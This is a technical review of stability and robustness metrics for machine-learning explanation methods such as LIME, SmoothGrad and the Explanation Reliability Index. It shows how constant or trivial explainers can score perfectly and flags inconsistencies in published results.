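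Other researchers test fewer inputs. *Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff* (2021) estimated local Lipschitz values from 35 documents with 15 perturbations each, a total of 560 explanations including the originals. That may be enough to compare typical values. But if 2% of documents had very unstable explanations, a sample of 35 would include none of them about half the time.

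Taking neighbours from the dataset avoids the need to generate perturbed inputs, but some records may then have no close neighbour. The comparisons in this version of the Lipschitz estimate are trivial to compute, but the explanations that LIME still has to produce are not, although Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call the estimate as a whole trivial to compute.

Klein and colleagues published 326,790 attribution maps, which anyone can use to compare explanations of different records without running a model. Tests that use new perturbations or reruns still need new explanations. When Klein and colleagues saved maps with 32-bit instead of 64-bit precision, rounding turned some maps into all zeros and made some scores infinite or undefined.

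Two changes to the procedure reduce the number of model calls without reducing accuracy. In tests that admit only neighbours with the same predicted class, the experimenter can check a neighbour's class before explaining it, so rejecting one takes a single model call instead of the 5,000 LIME would use to explain it. The experimenter can also compute several metrics from one set of perturbed inputs. Agarwal and colleagues generated their explanations once and computed all their stability measures from them. The same 51 explanations per record would also give max-sensitivity and average sensitivity without another model call.

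## Which bad explanations score well, and whether the metrics agree

An explainer can get perfect robustness scores without using the model. A programmer could write each of the following explainers in one line of code. The first returns the same vector of nonzero numbers for every applicant. The second returns the applicant's record as the attribution, so an income of 52 gets a score of 52. The third picks four of ten features at random and gives each a score of 1.

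### Three useless explainers

The table shows what these explainers would score for a model with two classes and ten features, using a radius of 0.1 and $K = 4$. Lower is better in the first four rows and higher in the rest.

| Measure | Same vector for everyone | Copy of the input | Random features, new draw each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz estimate | 0 | 1 | No upper limit |
| Max-sensitivity | 0 | 0.1 | 2.8 |
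| Average sensitivity | 0 | 0.09 | 2.2 |
| Relative input stability | 0 | 1 | Undefined |
| Reiteration similarity | 1 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Global consistency, classes 50/50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Global consistency, classes 90/10 | 0.82 | 1 | 0.82 |
| Estimated consistency, no repeated inputs | About 0.50 or 0.82 | 0 | About 0.50 or 0.82 |

Global consistency is the only measure here on which the constant explainer does badly. The explainer's score is the sum of the squared class shares, so it scores 0.82 on a 90/10 class split, which a reader could easily mistake for a good result.

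An explanation that copies the input has a true consistency of 1 but an estimated consistency of 0, as does one that highlights every word of a movie review. The copy's Lipschitz constant is 1, so it looks less stable than the correct loan attribution, whose constant is 0.10. Dividing the copied values by 100 would lower the copy's constant to 0.01 and make it look ten times as stable as the correct explanation.

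The random explainer fails the rerun test, as it should. However, if the experimenter resets the seed before every explanation, it picks the same four features for every applicant and becomes a constant explainer. (Setting the seed once, at the start of the whole test, doesn't have this effect, because later draws still differ.)

Reporting consistency alongside stability would expose a constant explainer, but not a slightly more elaborate one that stores two vectors, one for approved applicants and one for refused ones. This explainer tells applicants nothing beyond the decision, yet it scores well. Rerunning it changes nothing, and its global consistency is 1, both as a true value and as measured in any large sample. It also gets a perfect stability score in every test that admits only neighbours with the same prediction. Only a search that crosses the decision boundary would count against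 it.

A perfect stability score doesn't prove that an explanation is useless either. The loan model's plain gradient is the same for every applicant and is exactly right. An arbitrary constant would get the same stability scores, because they are computed without checking the attributions against what the model does. Telling the two apart requires a measure of faithfulness, which raises the question of whether an explainer can score well on both stability and faithfulness.

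### Does stability cost faithfulness?

In *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations*, Yeh and colleagues suggest, based on a lower bound on infidelity, that one may improve sensitivity and infidelity together. But the bound applies only to explanations that vary much more than the model does. Lowering sensitivity removes the bound but doesn't guarantee that infidelity falls, since the constant explainer has zero sensitivity and can still have high infidelity.

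The nearly straight model $f(x) = x + \sin(100x)/100$ shows when smoothing helps. At $x = 0.6283$ the gradient is 2. Averaging it over Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.02 gives 1.135. A user can multiply either number by a change in $x$ to forecast the change in the output:

| Increase in $x$ | Actual rise in output | Forecast from plain gradient | Forecast from smoothed gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
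| 0.001 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 | 0.0011 |
| 0.01 | 0.018 | 0.020 | 0.011 |
| 0.0314 | 0.031 | 0.063 | 0.036 |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.200 | 0.114 |

The plain gradient is more faithful for steps below about 0.017, and the smoothed gradient is more faithful for larger steps. Smoothing therefore improves both robustness and fidelity if the fidelity test uses steps large enough to average over small fluctuations in the model's output. If the test uses smaller steps, smoothing improves robustness but reduces fidelity. Researchers who disagree about this trade-off may be testing fidelity at different step sizes.

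*Is your explanation stable?* (2022) reports a result that fits this account. The paper applies a stabilising step called MeTFA to existing explainers. The stabilised versions of some explainers scored slightly lower than the originals on traditional faithfulness metrics, but significantly higher on "robust" faithfulness metrics, which the paper itself proposes. The paper suggests that unstabilised explanations may fit artifacts, which would inflate their scores on the traditional metrics. However, judging a stabilising method by robust metrics favours the method, so the lower scores on the traditional metrics deserve at least as much attention.

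In their 2024 benchmark, Klein and colleagues found no substantial gain in faithfulness or robustness from SmoothGrad or from VarGrad, a related method that uses the variance of the noisy explanations. SmoothGrad did produce more concentrated maps. The lack of a robustness gain is hard to reconcile with the experiments by Yeh and colleagues, in which smoothing roughly halved max-sensitivity on ImageNet. If new noise was drawn for each input in the benchmark, that randomness may have cancelled part of SmoothGrad's benefit.

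The same benchmark can be used to check for a trade-off between faithfulness and robustness. Klein and colleagues ranked each explainer on eleven faithfulness metrics and six robustness metrics. Across 14 explainers of models that classify 3D point clouds, the correlation between average faithfulness rank and average robustness rank is −0.69. LIME was the most faithful and the least robust. The most robust was an attention method, which builds its map from the weights a transformer uses to combine parts of its input, and it ranked second to last for faithfulness. The comparison isn't quite even, because attention methods work only on transformers, while the other explainers' ranks also reflect two other kinds of network. Without the three attention methods, the correlation is still −0.56.

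For 3D medical scans, however, the same calculation with 17 explainers gives +0.16. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP did badly on both properties, while Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines, ranked high on both. The trade-off therefore doesn't always hold, and on images one can often find an explainer that is better than another on both properties.

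In one study of tabular data, the most stable explainer was the least faithful. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) compared LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation, which replaces one feature at a time with its average and records the change in output. The study used 32 datasets and three types of model, and grouped the results by model performance. The table shows the range of the ten group averages for records that all three models classified correctly. Faithfulness here is a correlation between the attributions and the effects of perturbing the features, and its best value is 1.

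| Explainer | Faithfulness | Max-sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | −0.08 to 0.28 | 0.13 to 0.63 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.28 to 0.57 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Feature ablation | 0.81 to 0.94 | 0.70 to 5.9 |

The metric overstates feature ablation's faithfulness because, as Pereira and colleagues point out, it perturbs features in much the same way as the explainer does. LIME's low sensitivity may come from its settings. Pereira and colleagues gave LIME a narrow kernel, with a width of 0.1, and fitted its linear model with ridge regression, which penalises large weights. If most of the random samples fall outside the kernel, they hardly count in the fit, and the penalty pulls all the weights towards zero. LIME would then be close to a constant explainer, which is stable but unfaithful. The researchers themselves suspect that the kernel width harms LIME's faithfulness.

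### Testing the metrics themselves

A metric that couldn't detect random explanations would be useless for comparing real ones. In December 2024, *Meta-evaluating stability measures* tested max-sensitivity and average sensitivity in two ways where the right answer was supposed to be known.

The Perfect Explanation Test used a decision tree trained to predict a number from synthetic images of circles, squares and crosses on textured backgrounds. The explanation came from the tree itself, with each pixel on the path to the leaf credited for how much its split separated the training data. Both metrics passed by giving this explanation 0.000, the best possible score.

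The Random Output Test replaced the explanations with Gaussian noise and the predictions with uniform noise. The expected score was 1.0, but max-sensitivity scored 0.011 and average sensitivity 0.010, both nearly perfect. The paper concludes that the metrics are unreliable.

That conclusion goes too far, because the definition gives no basis for expecting a value of 1.0. Sensitivity has no upper limit. Two independent vectors of standard Gaussian noise with 784 entries are typically about 40 apart, so the formula as printed should give roughly 40 for an image the size of a handwritten digit, and more for a larger one. A score of 0.01 must come from something the formula leaves out. The paper attributes it to a rule that admits only perturbed inputs with similar predictions, but its printed equations restrict the distance between inputs, not between predictions. The software may also have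 divided the distances by some large number. This would be consistent with the two scores being nearly equal, because distances between long random vectors are all nearly the same, so their maximum barely exceeds their average. The test has probably exposed a problem in the implementation, which matters because most researchers compute these metrics with ready-made software.

The Perfect Explanation Test has a different weakness. It assumes that a correct explanation must be stable, although a decision tree may use different features for two nearly identical inputs. The tree used in the test had 64,337 nodes and a maximum depth of 3,064. The score of exactly zero suggests that the perturbations were too small to send any image down a different branch, and a broken metric that always returned zero would have passed too.

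In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) presented MetaQuantus, a framework for testing metrics without a known right answer. They reason that a good metric should hardly react to a minor disturbance and should react strongly to a disruptive one. They disturb either the input or the network's weights. A minor disturbance leaves the predicted class unchanged, for example by adding noise of up to 0.001 to the pixels. A disruptive one changes the class, for example by adding noise of up to 1.

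Four numbers between 0 and 1 make up the result, and their average is the overall score:

- After minor disturbances, the average p-value of a test for a difference between the old and new scores. A high value means that the scores hardly changed.
- After disruptive disturbances, 1 minus the same p-value.
- After minor disturbances, the share of explainers that keep their rank.
- After disruptive disturbances, the share of explanations that get a worse score than before.

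The table shows results for three explainers applied to ResNet-18 on ImageNet. In cells with two figures, one comes from perturbing the inputs and the other from perturbing the weights.

| Measure | Max-sensitivity | Local Lipschitz estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Scores stable under minor disturbance | 0.51, 0.45 | 0.57, 0.50 |
| Scores change under disruption | 0.59, 1.00 | 0.63, 0.49 |
| Ranks stable under minor disturbance | 0.94, 0.92 | 0.92, 0.90 |
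| Disrupted explanations score worse | 0.45, 0.02 | 0.43, 0.50 |
| Overall average | 0.61 | 0.62 |

Hedström and colleagues tested five categories of metrics on four image datasets, and the robustness and randomisation metrics had the highest overall scores. No metric scored a perfect 1 on ImageNet. Max-sensitivity's score of 0.61 is not far above the 0.50 that a fake metric averaged in their sanity check. The fake metric returned the same scores whatever the input, model or explanation, so it got full marks for resisting minor disturbances and none for reacting to disruption.

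The figures in the first row are better than they look, because about 0.5 is the most one can expect from max-sensitivity and the Lipschitz estimate. Both rely on random perturbations, and when only the random sampling changes, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average 0.5.

The last row is more troubling. If disruption had no systematic effect, about half of the explanations would score worse by chance, and three of the four figures are close to that. The fourth is 0.02, in the same test where the second row has 1.00. Max-sensitivity scores changed strongly under the disruption, but in 98% of cases the disrupted explanation didn't score as less stable. These scores may be correct, because a network with scrambled weights, or one given pure noise, can respond very little to small changes in its input, and its explanations would then be steady. Such a result is a fault in the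 metric, as Hedström and colleagues treat it, only if a stability score is meant to indicate overall quality.

They acknowledge that without knowing the correct explanations, they can test whether a metric behaves reliably, but not whether it measures the property it is named for.

### Do robustness metrics rank explainers alike?

Klein and colleagues published each explainer's rank on six robustness metrics. The sixth, Continuity, is an older measure of how smoothly an explanation varies. The table shows how well the metrics agree, using Spearman correlations between these rankings. The rankings cover 17 explainers for images and 3D scans, and 14 for point clouds.

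| Pair of metrics | Images | 3D scans | Point clouds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz estimate and max-sensitivity | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Relative input stability and relative output stability | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Local Lipschitz estimate and relative input stability | −0.04 | −0.21 | 0.42 |
| Local Lipschitz estimate and Continuity | −0.24 | −0.45 | −0.10 |
| Relative input stability and Continuity | −0.12 | 0.05 | −0.69 |

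The six metrics produce about three distinct rankings. The Lipschitz estimate and max-sensitivity nearly always agree, which makes sense because dividing by the perturbation size can't change the order much if all perturbations are about the same size. The three relative-stability metrics agree with one another just as closely because they share a numerator. These groups agree little with each other, and often tend slightly toward opposite rankings. On images, Integrated Gradients ranks first on both the Lipschitz estimate and max-sensitivity but 11th or 12th on the relative metrics. Expected Gradients ranks first on all three relative metrics but ninth on the Lipschitz estimate and seventh on max-sensitivity.

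Reporting a second metric from the same group therefore adds almost no information. *DocXEval*, for instance, measures robustness with max-sensitivity and average sensitivity. Averaging all six metrics has a related flaw, because it gives relative stability half of the weight. The benchmark's main conclusion about images still holds when the three groups are weighted equally. Expected Gradients keeps the best average rank for robustness, though Grad-CAM replaces the plain gradient in second place.

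Klein and colleagues measured disagreement in another way, by testing whether an explainer's ranks vary less between metrics than random ranks would. They did this separately for faithfulness, robustness and complexity, then averaged the results. The metrics agreed significantly in a large majority of cases for KernelSHAP and Expected Gradients, but in only about 27% of cases for occlusion, gradient × input and two other explainers. Agreement depended mainly on the explainer, and no particular network or dataset changed it much.

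The newer comparison by Pereira and colleagues does not report correlations between metrics, but it contradicts one of the clearest findings of the benchmark by Klein and colleagues. LIME was among the least stable explainers in the 2024 benchmark, while Pereira and colleagues call it generally the most stable in 2026. The two studies ran LIME very differently. Klein and colleagues used ten samples per explanation on high-dimensional data. Pereira and colleagues used 200 on tables, most of them far smaller than an image, and fitted LIME in a way that may have shrunk its weights.

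The ranking of methods in 2026 also depended on whether it used the largest or the average change. For records that every model classified correctly, LIME had the lowest max-sensitivity in all ten performance groups, but feature ablation had a lower average sensitivity than LIME in five of them. A few records with very large changes account for much of the difference. In one group of misclassified records, feature ablation's max-sensitivity reached 72.6.

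Some of these numbers also can't be right as described. For models with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy) between 90% and 95%, LIME's average sensitivity is 0.181 and its max-sensitivity is 0.172. The maximum of a set of numbers can't be smaller than their average, so the two metrics must have used different perturbations or different scaling.

### The Explanation Reliability Index

If robustness metrics capture different things, one response is to measure several kinds of stability and combine them. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, from February 2026, does this with its Explanation Reliability Index (ERI). Each part of the index starts from the drift $\Delta$, the average distance between the original explanation and the explanation after some small, realistic change. It then converts the drift into a score between 0 and 1:

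$$\text{ERI} = \frac{1}{1 + \Delta}$$

No drift gives 1, and a drift of 1 gives 0.5. The parts differ in what changes:

| Part | What changes |
|---|---|
| ERI-S | Small random noise in the input |
| ERI-R | One feature becomes a near-copy of another |
| ERI-M | The model moves to a later training checkpoint, or a new training seed |
| ERI-D | The distribution of the data shifts slightly |
| ERI-T | The input moves to the next step of a time series |

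A user can report the parts separately or combine them into one number.

The index is based on four axioms: explanations should be stable under small perturbations, consistent when features are redundant, smooth as the model evolves, and robust to mild shifts in the data. The formal version of the third axiom constrains only the formula for the score, not the explainer. It requires the score to fall as drift rises and to approach 1 as drift approaches 0, and $1/(1 + \Delta)$ meets both requirements whatever the explanations look like.

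The redundancy axiom does constrain explanations, but the constraint is questionable because it can lower the score of a correct one. Suppose the bank records debt twice and its model splits the weight evenly, so that the refused applicant's debt entry of −0.16 becomes two entries of −0.08. The axiom compares two explanations. The experimenter gets the first by deleting the second entry, which leaves −0.08 for debt, and the other by merging the two columns and explaining the applicant again, which gives −0.16. The drift is 0.08 and ERI-R is 0.93, although the explanations before and after the merge both correctly described how the model used its columns. An explainer that had given the whole −0.16 to the first column would have scored 1.

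The paper tested the index on brain recordings (EEG), motion data from smartphones, Norwegian electricity demand and CIFAR-10 images, and reports widespread failures among popular explainers. Integrated Gradients had an ERI-S of about 0.50 on each of the first three datasets and 0.99 on CIFAR-10, though the paper warns that drift in images isn't directly comparable with drift in tables and time series. Changing the distance measure hardly affected the ranking of explainers, with rank correlations of at least 0.92.

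Several of the published drifts are not credible as measurements:

- MCIR, a method from the same research group that discounts redundant features, has a drift of exactly 0 everywhere. A note explains that this holds by construction.
- Two measures of statistical dependence, mutual information and HSIC, have entries of 1.0 that are not drifts at all, according to the same note. The text describes both as having nearly perfect reliability in one passage and low reliability in another.
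- SHAP has a drift of −0.29 on the motion data. A distance can't be negative, and the formula would turn this one into a score of 1.41.
- Random explanations have less drift over time than Integrated Gradients on all three datasets. On the electricity data, this gives the random explanations an ERI-T of 0.99 and Integrated Gradients 0.51.

The last item resembles the fixed-seed problem. Fresh random scores should change at every time step, so the experiment may have reused the same draw across steps. But under input noise, the random baseline behaved as expected, with an ERI-S between 0.03 and 0.14.

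Combining several kinds of stability doesn't escape the objection about constant explanations, because a constant is stable under every one of these changes. The paper concedes this openly and includes a useful demonstration. It compares a real explainer with three trivial ones and gives each an $R^2$ for how useful its explanations are in a later prediction task:

| Explanation | ERI-T | Usefulness ($R^2$) |
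|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| Depends only on the label | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Average attribution, the same for all inputs | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| Arbitrary constant | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Reliability over time never rises with usefulness here, and the two least useful explanations get perfect scores. According to an appendix, the index doesn't merely reward smoothness, because a smooth explainer can still fail when features are redundant or time passes. That is true, but a constant explanation can still get the top score.

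The proposed remedy is to use the index only together with a test that the explanations are useful, or at least not trivial. Such a test would exclude the constant attribution and probably the average one. Depending on how strict it is, it might well admit the explanation that depends only on the label. With an $R^2$ of 0.73 and three times the real explainer's ERI-T, that explanation could then rank first.
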